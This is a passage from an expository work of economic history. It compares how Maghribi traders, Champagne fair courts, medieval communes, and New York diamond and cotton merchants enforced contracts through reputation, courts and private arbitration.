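Greif also answered his critics by counting the court documents in Gil's main collection. He found 29 among its 745 documents. Seventeen of these have nothing to do with trade, and 13 of the 17 concern the estates of dead traders, which a court had to settle whether or not anyone wanted to sue. The other 12 are six contracts, three documents from disputes with overseas agents, and three deeds that may have followed such disputes. So at most six of the 745 documents, or 0.8 per cent, come from lawsuits over an agent's conduct.

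He also read every tenth document in Gil's two collections, 83 in all. In 2008 he reported that one of them mentioned a legal dispute between Maghribis over an agent's conduct. In 2012 he reported two, along with three trade disputes involving outsiders.

For her dissertation, Goldberg coded the text of a 15 per cent sample of about 900 documents. Just over 1 per cent of the text concerned legal action of any kind. Where she could identify the traders' arrangement, 75 per cent of the text on agency business concerned formal friendships, which needed no legal contract, and 25 per cent concerned partnerships. Greif uses this figure in the abstract of his 2008 paper to claim that about 75 per cent of agency relations had no legal contract. He argues that traders had no reason to write at greater length about one arrangement than the other. But two friends could also be partners, as Goitein observed,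 so the figure does not show that three-quarters of merchants had no contract with their agents.

Even so, it counts heavily against the 2008 claim that legal contracts were the general rule. That claim relied partly on a remark by Gil that all partnerships rested on a deed drawn up by a court. Edwards and Ogilvie took "partnerships" to mean every kind of business association, but on the page they cite, Gil listed partnership as one of four kinds. Also, in a third of the contracts for long-distance partnerships, the merchant gave up some or all of his right to sue the partner who acted as agent.

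Some of the evidence for legal enforcement also looks weaker in context. Edwards and Ogilvie wrote that the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make Maghribi debtors pay other Maghribis. But in the case Greif traced, the crew of a Muslim ship had delayed accepting a trader's flax, which left him short of money, and then sent soldiers against him when he paid late. The debtor whose case went before the sultan owed 4,000 dinars and was probably a Muslim. Four of the five cases in which traders submitted accounts or letters to a court concerned estates, where the judges had to decide only whether a paper was genuine, not whether a distant agent had reported honestly.

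The counts show that merchants rarely sued their overseas agents. They do not show how much the possibility of a lawsuit deterred cheating, because a court that people feared might hear very few cases. Greif accepts this, and he uses the same reasoning to explain why the letters contain so little direct evidence of boycotts, since a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. We therefore cannot tell from the rarity of lawsuits and boycotts which of the two threats was working.

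Comparing the number of legal cases with the number of quarrels would be more useful than comparing it with all documents. Greif says that about 5 per cent of the letters mention a dispute of some kind. At that rate, his sample of 83 should contain about four, and two of its documents concern agency disputes that reached the legal system. With numbers this small, the true share of disputes that did so could be far lower than half, but the numbers don't support the idea that traders who had fallen out avoided court.

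Edwards and Ogilvie answered in 2012 that the surviving papers are a biased sample. Muslim courts wrote in Arabic script, and the traders left papers in Hebrew script in the synagogue's storeroom, so the courts' records would mostly be missing. Greif replies in *The Maghribi traders* that eleventh-century Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts. Many papers in Arabic script also reached the storeroom, apparently because people did not bother to sort them. One published collection has 159 Arabic legal documents, at least 16 of which record business between people of different faiths. Only one of the 16 concerns long-distance trade, and in it a Jewish trader complains that a qadi had confiscated his goods.

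He adds that traders filled their letters with personal and business news and would surely have mentioned a lawsuit, whichever court heard it. This is a good reason to doubt that hundreds of cases have vanished. Some may have, but missing records cannot support the 2008 claim that the documents show widespread use of the law. The bias is also a problem for Greif, because a letter to a Muslim agent would probably have been in Arabic script and would have ended up in the agent's house. The storeroom may therefore understate how often Maghribis hired outsiders.

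### How gossip and lawsuits worked together

In the few surviving lawsuits, traders used both the law and reputation in the same dispute. Around 1040 Ya'qub ibn Allan of Fustat complained to the Jewish court there that Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, had kept the proceeds of a sale. He had already appealed several times without success. Now he made the threat Harbord quotes, to tell Jewish communities in east and west what Yahya had done. He singled out Jerusalem, where almost every Jewish community had representatives.

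When a power of attorney against Yahya arrived in Tunisia, he wrote that people "became agitated and hostile to me", and those who owed him money held it back. Edwards and Ogilvie say that this power of attorney concerned a different matter, and that the unpaid money belonged to his father's estate. Greif answers that it was all one quarrel and that Yahya was responsible for his father's obligations anyway. On either reading, a legal document set off the hostility and gave Yahya's debtors an excuse to keep his money, so they gained from punishing him.

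Yahya said he would obey if his opponents sued him, but that his only wish was "to be cleared" by a judge. The court in Fustat had failed to make him pay, yet traders evidently cared what a judge thought. Greif himself says courts also helped define what counted as misconduct.

In a case from 1085, neither the courts nor the prospect of losing his good name had deterred a trader from cheating his partner. Yahuda ben Musa of Alexandria had formed a partnership with Abraham ben Faraj in about 1075, and for ten years Abraham avoided him and sent neither accounts nor money. Yahuda went to law only when he heard that Abraham was in Fustat, where he asked another trader to represent him. Greif concedes that reputation failed here, but points out that Abraham had made a large profit by trading with Byzantine merchants, which would have made cheating unusually attractive.

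Goldberg's work allows for both reputation and law. Goldberg (2011) argues in *Making Reputation Work* that the business community, acting as a group, did help to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed. According to the publisher's description of her later book, Goldberg (2012), the merchants used both personal gossip and legal mechanisms. In her earlier dissertation, she wrote that the merchant community, not the courts, did much of the enforcement, particularly against agents. She found that about 15 per cent of the content of the letters concerned other traders' behaviour, more than any other subject except the transactions themselves.

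But little of this talk was about cheating. According to Greif, Goldberg found that the traders wrote more about legal action than about the temptation to cheat, and much more about what sort of agent a man was. She concluded that reputation mainly affected the terms on which a man worked. If she is right, a trader with a poor reputation might still find work but on worse terms, a milder sanction than exclusion. She also suggested that the traders' phrase "our associates", which Greif applies to the Maghribis, covered Arabic-speaking Jewish traders more widely. Greif replies that his argument would work just as well for this larger group.

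In *HLS Private Law Workshop; Lisa Bernstein, Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (Again)*, Goold (2017) introduces a paper in which Bernstein, who had studied the diamond dealers, returns to the controversy. She sees the traders as clusters joined by bridging individuals, rather than as one close-knit group. News would pass easily within a cluster but would reach another only through someone with ties to both. A merchant like Naharay, who had more than 90 overseas agents, would be well placed to pass it on, and a trader who lost his goodwill could lose far more than one client.

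A network of this kind could deter cheating without a boycott by every Maghribi. In the earlier example of the agent in Palermo, a boycott covering about 56 per cent of his future trade was enough. If he did most of his business within one cluster, its members could deter him alone. If he spread his trade evenly over several, the clusters would need the bridging merchants to carry the news between them, and he would have more to gain from staying on good terms with those few merchants. A partial boycott fits the evidence about Abun better than one by the whole group, because only a handful of correspondents are known to have avoided him.

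### What could settle the remaining dispute

Both sides now agree that the traders used courts to register contracts and settle estates, and occasionally to pursue an agent. They also agree that a trader's reputation among people he had not wronged affected how he behaved. According to *The Maghribi traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie also accept that formal friendships depended on reputation. The two sides still disagree about whether merchants with no stake in a quarrel refused to hire the accused man, and whether the Maghribis differed in this from merchants in Europe.

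Greif points out that some merchants would not have hired an accused trader even without the accusation, so evidence that nobody hired him would not be enough. A better test would be to list the correspondents of every trader accused of cheating in the letters, before and after the accusation, and compare him with similar traders whom nobody accused. It would support Greif if the accused trader lost merchants who had no tie to the victim, and would favor the critics' account if he lost only the victim and the victim's relatives and close associates. The sample would be small, since 5 per cent of the 818 documents in Gil's two collections is about 40.

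A test of the courts' influence would instead have to compare agents who lived within reach of a court with agents who could easily leave its area. If merchants trusted the first group with larger consignments on similar terms, the law probably helped keep agents honest even when nobody sued.

The comparison with Europe needs letters from the same period. Greif contrasts the gossip in the Maghribi letters with the archive of the Brignole family of Genoa, where none of the thousands of letters reveals the details of a deal to an outsider. But the Brignole letters date from the sixteenth century. Genoa's surviving evidence from the twelfth century is largely notaries' records, which would contain contracts whether or not the merchants also gossiped.

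## Merchant judges and group liability at medieval fairs

The Maghribi traders mostly dealt with people they or their associates knew. At a large fair, a merchant might buy from someone he had never heard of and would never see again. Once the seller had gone home, a judge at the fair could not easily seize his goods. Milgrom and colleagues argue that strangers can still trade safely if a judge hears disputes and records who has failed to pay damages, even if the judge cannot make anyone pay.

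In their model, each trader meets one partner each period and never meets the same partner twice. If both are honest, each gains 1. If one cheats an honest partner, he gains more than 1 and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither gains anything, as if they had not traded. Traders cannot see how other people's deals turned out, so a cheat's next partner does not know that he cheated, and without a judge everyone cheats.

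With a judge, each deal goes through six steps:

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to find out whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two of them trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who paid the fee may accuse his partner of cheating, at a further cost to himself.
4. If the accusation is true, the judge awards him damages.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. If he refuses, the judge puts the unpaid judgment on his record permanently.

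In the paper's most demanding numerical example, a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 7 instead of 1. A query costs 1/3 and an appeal costs 3. The victim receives only half the value of any damages the cheat pays, as might happen if the cheat's wealth were in land. The discount factor is again 0.9.

A cheat will pay damages if they cost him no more than his future trade is worth. Damages of 3 cost him 6, because of the loss in transfer. If he pays, he can go on trading and earn 1 less the query fee in each period, which is worth 9 × 2/3 = 6 today. If he refuses, nobody will trade with him again. The two amounts are equal, so he has just enough reason to pay.

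The victim can foresee this, so he appeals, because damages of 3 cover the cost of appealing. By appealing, he also gives the judge the information that other traders need, even if he doesn't care about them. A trader tempted to cheat expects to gain an extra 6 and then lose 6, so he may as well be honest.

Traders pay to query the judge because they cannot appeal otherwise, and a partner who knows this will cheat them. The fee is 1/3, and the deal it secures is worth 1 to the trader. The fees also give the judge an income when there are no disputes. If a query turns up an unpaid judgment against the partner, the trader has a selfish reason to walk away, because the partner has already lost his good standing and would cheat again and ignore a second judgment.

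### What the judge can charge

Write g for the extra gain from cheating, Q for the query fee, and D for what the damages cost the cheat in total. Let A be the value of D at which the damages just cover the victim's appeal. The system works if

the larger of g and A ≤ D ≤ (1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ)

Damages must be high enough to deter cheating and to make an appeal worthwhile, but low enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave the market. In the example, both minimums and the maximum are 6, so damages must be exactly 6. If the query fee rose to 0.4, a place in the market would be worth only 5.4, and a cheat would refuse to pay 6. If an appeal cost 3.5, damages would have to be 7 to make appealing worthwhile, and he would refuse to pay that too. If the temptation to cheat and the cost of appealing were both halved, the judge could charge up to 2/3 for a query.

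When the system works, nobody cheats, so traders regularly pay only the query fee, with no appeals or damages to pay for. The judge also needs to keep very little information, because a trader who cheated and then paid damages is back in good standing, as in Harbord's account of compensation among the Maghribis.

The model assumes that the judge always discovers the truth. This is more plausible in a dispute over a bale of cloth that both parties can bring before him than in one over a sale in a distant port, where Greif doubted that any court could find out what had happened.

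### A judge who takes bribes

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who demands a bribe from a trader in good standing and threatens to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. The trader cannot warn anyone else, and the judge is certain to carry out his threat.

The trader's best defence is to refuse to pay the judge and sit out one period. He loses one deal and the judge loses a fee, but the trader can start afresh in the next period. He refuses because he expects that anyone who pays once will have to pay every time, until the judge has taken all his profits. If the judge expects traders to refuse, he gains nothing by demanding payment.

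This works only if the trader would rather keep his place in the market than pay the bribe, cheat one last partner and leave. With the numbers above, he would pay a bribe of up to 0.67, because the last fraud would bring him about 6.67 (7 less the query fee) and his place in the market is worth 6. He would refuse only if the discount factor were about 0.91 or higher. Future trade therefore has to be worth a little more to prevent this kind of extortion than to deter ordinary cheating.

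A trader with a genuine unpaid judgment against him could also bribe the judge to hide it, cheat an unsuspecting partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Both would gain, so neither would have a reason to refuse. Milgrom and colleagues call this kind of bribery the most difficult problem and do not solve it.

### The courts at the Champagne fairs

The counts of Champagne, who governed almost independently of the French king, held six fairs a year in four towns. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth and wool there, and Italians and Provençals sold spices and luxuries. From about 1180 until the 1290s these fairs were the centre of European trade. Milgrom and colleagues thought that the fairs worked much like the model, in that a merchant did not have to ask about each partner because the fairs admitted only people in good standing. Dixit and Richman have both used the example since.

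In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the evidence and found no private judges. The fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had taken for private judges, were officials appointed by the counts. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Milgrom and colleagues had mentioned that cheats were imprisoned at the fairs, but the judge in their model has no power to imprison anyone.

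Foreign merchants could also use the counts' ordinary courts, town courts and church courts. A 1252 charter for the town of Provins let them choose between the count's officials and the mayor, whose lodges stood side by side at the fair. The priory of St Ayoul had jurisdiction over the town for the first week of the autumn fair, and its court customarily sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie think competition for cases encouraged all these courts to be impartial.

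The counts earned a great deal from the fairs and worked to protect merchants on the road. But the French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297 royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The other five fairs yielded about 5,800 livres in tax around 1275 and 8,383 in 1296, but only 3,320 in 1298–9. This is strong evidence that the fairs depended on their rulers, but weaker evidence about how merchants made each other pay, since no private judge could have protected the Flemish from the king.

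A court at the fairs could seize a debtor or his goods only while they were within reach. After about 1260, the wardens could write to the authorities where an absent debtor lived. If at least three letters failed, they could threaten to ban merchants under those authorities from the fairs. But Edwards and Ogilvie find no such bans for ordinary merchants' debts in the eighty years before that, when the fairs were already flourishing. They suggest that a debtor who fled in those years would have faced prosecution if he returned, and that most merchants valued the fairs too much to stay away.

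This is close to the model of Milgrom and colleagues, in which a cheat pays because he wants to go on trading. The main difference is that a debtor who returned to Champagne risked arrest, while in the model traders would only refuse to deal with him.

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the model loses its main historical example, but its calculations still hold because they do not depend on who appoints the judge. A count's official could have kept the same record. However, the fairs cannot show that a judge without coercive power would have been enough. The private arbitrators of the diamond trade are a better test of that.

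Milgrom and colleagues also argue that state courts eventually took over because they made promises easier to enforce, though traders could already enforce them without a state. When a state can seize a cheat's property, traders don't have to check every partner.

### Whether merchants had their own law

Milgrom and colleagues wrote that by the end of the eleventh century the "law merchant", a code that merchants developed themselves, governed most commerce in Europe with uniform standards. Many legal scholars have said much the same. Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, argues that no such law existed and that merchants did not need one. The rules they shared across Europe usually came from contracts and legislation. Their customs were mostly local, because customs usually change when people take them elsewhere. Brokers and other intermediaries let merchants trade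 under unfamiliar customs. In *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), Kadens adds that well-developed trading infrastructure left little need for a special law.

Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates three claims that are often made together: that merchants' law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other legal systems, and that it grew out of custom. Historians have found almost no archival evidence of a universal customary law. Medieval continental sources do not use the term *lex mercatoria*, and English ones use it almost entirely for special procedures. The Champagne fairs had similar procedures. In 1299 the fair-wardens described "good and hasty law" as the custom of the fairs, although some of their efforts to pursue absent debtors took years.

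Some scholars make the milder claim that merchants' law was largely customary and essentially the same across Europe. Dyble objects that they mistake a long process, in which merchants' practices gradually shaped the law, for a body of law that existed at a particular time. *One More Time With Feeling*, a Mercatus Center paper, rejects the word "myth", but there it is defending the role of merchants' law in modern disputes.

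The model does not require a uniform law, because two merchants at Provins only have to know what the judge there will treat as cheating, and they can learn that from local custom. Common rules would matter more if judges at several fairs acted on each other's records. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which has only one market, doesn't explain how news of a merchant's dishonesty would reach other markets.

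### Holding a whole town liable

Greif explains trade between strangers differently in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, another part of his 2006 book. In his account, a merchant did not need to know anything about his partner's past. Many European towns were self-governing communes, with courts that could use force locally but favoured their own citizens. Under what Greif calls the "community responsibility system", these courts held every merchant from a town liable for the debts of that town's other merchants.

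Suppose a Florentine borrows 100 from a Londoner and goes home without repaying. The lender complains to a court in London, which asks the court in Florence to compensate him. If Florence refuses, the London court takes goods worth 100 from any Florentines in the city. Florence can protect its merchants only by ending its trade with London. If that trade is worth 50 a year to them, giving it up would cost 450 at a discount factor of 0.9. Florence therefore does better to make the borrower pay, even if its judges don't care about Londoners.

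The borrower may be old, or may not plan to visit London again, so he might not mind losing his reputation there. But he has to live in Florence, where a court can seize his goods. Other Florentines have a reason to punish him for cheating a stranger, because he has put their own goods at risk. The commune will also go on trading after he dies, so it always has something to lose.

Greif (2006), in *History Lessons*, calls exchange impersonal when a merchant's decision to trade does not depend on dealing with the same partner again, knowing his past conduct, or being able to warn others about him. The Londoner needs none of these. He does have to know who the borrower is and which town he comes from, and Greif argues that communes had an incentive to provide ways of proving this. (The same need would arise if firms had to answer for their AI agents.)

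Because the courts seized goods by force, this was not strictly private ordering. But neither court could use force in the other's territory, so an agreement between citizens of the two towns still depended on their wish to keep trading.

Greif relies mainly on records from Florence and England, but he has also presented the Champagne fairs as a prime example of group liability. Edwards and Ogilvie disagree. Only Italian and Provençal merchants ever had consuls with jurisdiction over them at the fairs, and none did before 1245. Other important groups, such as the Flemish, never had their own courts there. Also, when an authority failed to act, the fair wardens banned the merchants under its jurisdiction, who might have no connection with the debtor.

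In 1299–1300, the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine for a debt of 1,600 livres to a merchant of Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's account and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London from the fairs, rather than those of Florence. Such threats did not always work. London had put the wardens off for seven years, and merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban.

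This evidence makes it unlikely that communal liability explains the rise of the fairs, but it does not show that the system was unimportant elsewhere. Edwards and Ogilvie report that merchants still owed money from the fairs sometimes asked their home governments to penalise the debtor's compatriots. The threat against London also relied on the incentive Greif describes, since innocent merchants would suffer unless their own reluctant authorities acted against the debtor.

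### Why group liability declined

According to Greif, the system was declining by the late thirteenth century because trading communities had become larger, more numerous and more varied. The trade that the system supported had probably helped them grow.

As a commune grows, its people are less able to tell who belongs, so a dishonest trader can more easily pass himself off as a citizen, borrow on the town's credit and disappear. The town must then either pay the debt of a man it cannot punish or disown him and leave the lender with nothing. If lenders have to investigate every claim of citizenship, trading with strangers takes more work.

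Growth also made citizens' interests diverge, so fewer of them had reason to support the system. A merchant who had never borrowed abroad could lose a cargo over the debt of a fellow citizen he had never met. A rich merchant who could get credit on his own name gained little from the town's guarantee, yet he had the most goods for a foreign court to seize.

*Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* (Greif 2002) traces how states gradually replaced communal liability with individual liability under territorial law where political conditions allowed. A creditor could then pursue only the debtor, so a foreign creditor needed a court that would treat him fairly even without the threat of reprisals.

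## Diamond and cotton merchants who judge their own disputes

The New York Diamond Dealers Club resembles the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model more closely than the Champagne fairs do. Its arbitrators are dealers elected by the other members. They cannot arrest a debtor or seize his stones, but they can tell every major diamond market in the world that he has not paid. Bernstein described the club from its by-laws and conversations with dealers in the late 1980s, when it had about 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list.

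### Why dealers sell on credit

Diamonds are easy to steal because they are small, valuable and hard to trace. In an Independent Institute review of Richman's book on the trade, Lee Benham notes that a pound of them can be worth more than $30 million. A buyer who takes stones away before paying can fly abroad and sell them there.

Dealers could avoid this risk by exchanging stones for cash on the spot, and they often do in small deals, but few buyers have enough cash for larger ones. When Bernstein wrote, De Beers controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's supply of uncut diamonds. It sold them by the box to between 150 and 200 chosen dealers, who had to pay in full within seven days. A dealer who cut his own stones needed three or four months to sort, cut, polish and sell them, but banks would lend to him because De Beers had already vetted him. Smaller buyers found it harder to borrow,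 so sellers gave them thirty or sixty days to pay, about as long as it takes to cut a stone.

Bernstein and Richman give different reasons why dealers keep these debts out of court. Bernstein argues that a court would award too little, too late. A lawsuit in New York could take up to three years, during which a dealer who was owed money might miss profitable purchases or default on his own debts. Courts rarely compensate for such losses because they are hard to measure. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, puts more weight on the danger of theft and flight, which courts cannot prevent. If Bernstein is right, many industries could gain from having their own judges. Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, thinks that very few other trades, perhaps none, need to abandon the courts as completely as diamond dealers have.

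### Joining the club and making a deal

To join, a dealer needed two years in the trade and had to answer any questions the directors asked. The club posted his photograph for ten days so that members could object. If it admitted him, he paid $5,000 and then $1,000 a year, and the directors could remove him for any reason during the first two years. A dealer from out of town could trade in the hall only if a member introduced him and guaranteed his debts there. In return for taking that risk, the member could collect 1 per cent of each deal the visitor made.

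A dealer who belonged to any of the twenty bourses, or trading clubs, in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses could trade at all of them. According to Richman's *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, members of the New York club later handled over 95 per cent of the diamonds imported into the United States.

Two dealers make a binding agreement by shaking hands and saying "mazel u'broche" (luck and blessing). They don't have to write anything down, but they often do when an offer is still open. The buyer's offer is written on an envelope containing the stone, and he signs across the seal. Unless the terms say otherwise, he cannot withdraw until one o'clock the next day. If he regrets the offer and stops answering his phone, the seller can write an acceptance on the envelope and have a club director certify the time.

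The envelope also protects the seller from his own broker. Without it, a broker who received an offer of $500 a carat could report $400 and keep the difference, much as the overseas agent in Palermo could under-report a sale. Bernstein points out that reputation would be a poor safeguard because such cheating is hard to detect.

### From an unpaid debt to expulsion

Suppose a buyer takes stones worth $200,000 on sixty-day terms and then does not pay. The seller files a complaint and pays a small fee. An elected committee decides whether the two men disagree about any important fact. If they don't, it can fine the buyer up to $1,000 or bar him from the trading hall for up to twenty days. If they do, the case goes to arbitration, but both men must first try conciliation with a panel of three.

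Most disputes end at conciliation. Bernstein reports about 150 complaints a year and estimates that 85 per cent settle at this stage, but she also says that 30 to 40 go to judgment, which implies a settlement rate between 73 and 80 per cent.

The arbitrators have ten days after the hearing to decide. They rely on the customs of the trade, common sense and some Jewish law, and turn to ordinary legal principles last. They give no reasons for their decisions. Many dealers found the decisions unpredictable and thought the arbitrators liked to split the difference, which gave dealers another reason to settle.

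Awards can exceed what the victim lost. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it and apologised, but the accusation had already spread through the club. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

The buyer in the example can appeal to five other arbitrators, but he must pay three times the original fee and deposit cash or security for the whole award. An appeal is therefore a poor way to delay payment.

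If he has not complied within ten working days, the club posts the decision and his photograph in its rooms and informs the other bourses. The bourses have all agreed to enforce one another's awards as far as local law allows. Members are personally liable for their firms' debts. The trade publication IDEX Online describes dealers selling personal assets to pay part of what they owe, and says the two sides usually settle within weeks, if not days. The club gives a bankrupt member longer to pay, but he must still provide for payment of the whole debt.

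The seller could ask a New York court to confirm the award, though winners rarely need to. The buyer would then owe an extra 15 per cent, or $30,000, for legal costs. If he is an Orthodox Jew, the arbitrators can also bring him before a rabbinical court, which can exclude him from the religious community.

They can suspend him from the club or expel him. They usually prefer suspension, because an expelled dealer has little left to lose and may sue. He can reapply as a new member after two years, but the waiting list is long and other dealers may still shun him.

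In 2008 a New York panel used these powers to award about $640,000 against a dealer abroad, a member of the Israel Diamond Exchange who had not attended the hearing (Even-Zohar 2008, *Arbitration Justice in Absentia*). According to a later column in IDEX Online, the club's rules required a case to begin within sixty days of the complaint, so after a request for an adjournment it moved the hearing to 4 March, the latest date allowed. It faxed the new date to the defendants' offices in Hong Kong, Shanghai and New York, and to the world federation and the Israeli exchange. When nobody appeared for the defendants, the arbitrators heard the other side's evidence and made their finding two days later. The losers then had ten working days to pay under the rules before the club could post their pictures around the world and move towards suspension or expulsion.

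Expulsion works only if other dealers think the offence matters. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that he published a price list. Rapaport had not broken any contracts, and the club could not shut him out of the industry. He sued, the club readmitted him, and he later became one of its arbitrators. After his lawsuit and a federal antitrust inquiry, the club began waiting for a court to affirm the arbitrators' decision before expelling a member.

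### The uses and costs of secrecy

If the loser pays promptly, the club keeps the whole case secret. This gives him a strong reason to pay. It also protects the seller, because other dealers might take a public dispute as a sign that he was short of cash or hard to deal with, and charge him more for credit. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model likewise records only unpaid judgments.

Publishing only the amounts could also mislead people. A dealer who lost a $200,000 case over an honest misunderstanding would look worse than one who lost a $5,000 case for theft. To prevent this, the arbitrators would have to publish findings of fact, and Bernstein expects that dealers would then demand rules of evidence and other procedures that would slow the system down.

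But secrecy can keep useful information from other dealers. In one case, a dealer sold a diamond without disclosing a treatment that hid its flaws. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because the treatment was so new that a careful dealer might not have known about it. They intended to fine later offenders heavily. One arbitrator wanted to publish an explanation, since dealers who heard only about the small fine might think the offence was minor.

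A columnist at IDEX Online made a more serious complaint, alleging that an arbitration in the early 2000s had given the club early evidence of fraud involving diamond grading certificates. The club replied, also in IDEX Online, that its arbitrators and its leaders were separate bodies. If so, the leaders may not have known about the case, but secrecy within the club would also have kept the warning from people who could act on it.

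Bernstein thinks reputation does more than arbitration to keep dealers honest. Dealers told her they offered members and non-members the same terms, though they could not compel a non-member to arbitrate. If arbitration mattered much, non-members should have paid more for credit. But this evidence is only what dealers said about their prices, and some of their behaviour suggests that arbitration did matter to them. Dealers who left a new club in Los Angeles gave its lack of arbitration as one reason.

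### Why dealers and brokers do not run away

A dealer near retirement has little future trade to lose. Suppose a dealer earns $100,000 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9. If he expects his business to continue indefinitely, its future profits are worth $900,000 today, so he would not steal a parcel worth $500,000. If he will trade for only two more years, they are worth $171,000, and the theft would pay.

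Richman argues that family succession solves this problem. A dealer who wants to leave his business to his children must also leave them a good name, so he stays honest through his last deal. If he values their profits as much as his own, the figure is $900,000 again. The club also made it easier for members' children and their spouses to join.

This cannot explain why many cutters and brokers stay honest, since they handle other people's diamonds but have no valuable business to pass on. A broker who earns $50,000 a year would lose future income worth $450,000, yet he may be carrying stones worth several million. Many of these workers in New York are ultra-Orthodox Jews. Richman argues that they stay honest because if they stole, they would lose their place in a community that matters to them as much as money. He asked one such man, who was fairly poor and held millions of dollars' worth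 of stones, why he didn't leave with them. The man replied, "Where would I go?" In his review for the Independent Institute, Benham adds that a dealer who cheats also harms his children's careers and marriage prospects.

Richman supports his argument with the rise of the Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from Gujarat in India who also belong to a close community and do business through family networks. Antwerp, a centre of the diamond trade, had twenty-five Jain families in 1937, and Jains have since come to dominate the trade there. Their rise fits his view that dealers need a community that can punish them. But Richman also credits their success to low wages and an old tradition of diamond cutting, so their rise does not show how much the community's sanctions contributed. A comparison with equally skilled and low-paid cutters who lacked such a community would be more informative.

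### Strict rules in the cotton trade

American cotton merchants also judge their own disputes, though they do not share a religion or ethnic background. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) studies them through interviews and arbitration files. Much of what follows comes from Johnston's sympathetic critique, *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?* (2001).

Mills often buy cotton by telephone without seeing it, and its quality is hard to describe exactly, so they need to trust the seller. Reputations used to spread through personal contact. Members of the Memphis Cotton Exchange met every day, and mill owners were leading men in small southern towns. More recently the trade has added formal sources of information. New merchants can learn the rules in an eight-week summer course, and trade publications rate the financial responsibility of buyers and sellers.

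The written rules are strict and make damages easy to calculate. Suppose a merchant agrees to sell a mill 100,000 pounds of cotton at 60 cents a pound and fails to deliver when the market price is 65 cents. He owes the difference of 5 cents a pound, or $5,000, plus a penalty of half a cent a pound, or $500. The arbitrators do not ask how the two firms treated each other in earlier deals. A merchant who refuses to pay can lose his membership in the exchange and the shippers' associations, but a mill that refuses keeps its membership in the mills' association.

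Unlike the diamond arbitrators, the board that hears disputes between merchants and mills gives reasons for its decisions, and it sends its opinions to all members of the largest mill associations. The opinions often include remarks about proper business conduct, even when that conduct does not affect the result.

Firms that are still doing business with each other are much more flexible than these rules. A merchant's reputation depends partly on his willingness to renegotiate when circumstances change. Bernstein argues that strict rules support this flexibility because each side knows what it can enforce later. For example, a mill might allow a merchant two extra weeks after bad weather. If arbitrators could treat that favour as a change to the contract, the mill might be reluctant to grant it. Under the strict rules, it can allow the extra time and still insist on punctual delivery later.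 Once the relationship has ended, neither side can expect favours in return, and a simple rule lets them settle the account cheaply.

Johnston gives the name "Bernstein Conjecture" to the wider idea that courts may best encourage reasonable business conduct by ignoring norms of reasonableness when they decide cases. This conflicts with American commercial law, which directs courts to consider how merchants behave.

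Johnston doubts that Bernstein's evidence shows the cotton system is better than the courts. Bernstein found that Memphis arbitrators had mentioned custom only three times between 1944 and 1991, but she did not count how often courts mention it in similar cases. She also cited 91 decisions in which cotton arbitrators seem to have split the difference because they thought it fair. The two main tribunals each heard only about two cases a year, too few for traders to learn much about one another. Johnston suspects that many of these cases involved firms that were closing anyway.

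Still, the cotton trade supports Bernstein's view that merchants may want their own judges even when their goods are hard to run away with. Cotton is far bulkier than diamonds of the same value. The cotton merchants also show that private arbitration can work without the religious sanctions that Richman emphasises, although the traders in Memphis met daily and knew one another.

### How trust weakened in the diamond trade

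Some of the conditions that kept diamond dealers honest were already weakening when Bernstein studied them. In the late 1970s the Gemological Institute of America began issuing grading certificates, which allowed people with little expertise to enter the market. The certificates and published price lists made polished stones easier to compare and reduced profits, so dealers had less to lose by cheating.

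Dealers also knew each other less well. Younger ones had begun writing down the main terms of their deals because they worried about misunderstandings and broken promises. After Rapaport's lawsuit, most parties brought lawyers to arbitrations. The president of the world federation feared that the trade would slowly lose its independence from the courts unless the bourses could resolve disputes quickly and predictably.

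Competition from India then changed who was in the trade. By 2008, according to Richman, Indian workers polished nine out of ten diamonds, while Israel's cutting industry was steadily declining. In the New York club, the Indian share of the membership grew from 2 per cent in the late 1980s to about 15 per cent by 2006. Many of the newcomers had close communities of their own, but a Jain dealer had no reason to fear a rabbinical court. As dealers traded more across communities, they had to rely more on sanctions that applied to everyone.

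De Beers had helped provide such sanctions. It rewarded dealers who followed its rules with better stones, and it used its control of supply to press new diamond centres to set up bourses and arbitration. Its share of the rough supply later fell to about 65 per cent. Richman adds that it began to bypass the dealers by selling branded diamonds directly to consumers, while consumers' demands for political oversight exposed the dealers' secretive networks to scrutiny. GIA's *Rough Diamond Auctions* (2014) reports that De Beers and other producers also began to sell some rough stones by auction and sealed bids. Supporters said this opened the supply to more dealers. If so, a good reputation with De Beers would have mattered less.

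The 2008 credit crisis put more pressure on dealers who were already short of money. A column in IDEX Online reported that people the trade had always trusted were suddenly behaving out of character, though most dealers were not. A dealer who expects to go bankrupt has little to lose by cheating, even if he has been honest for thirty years.

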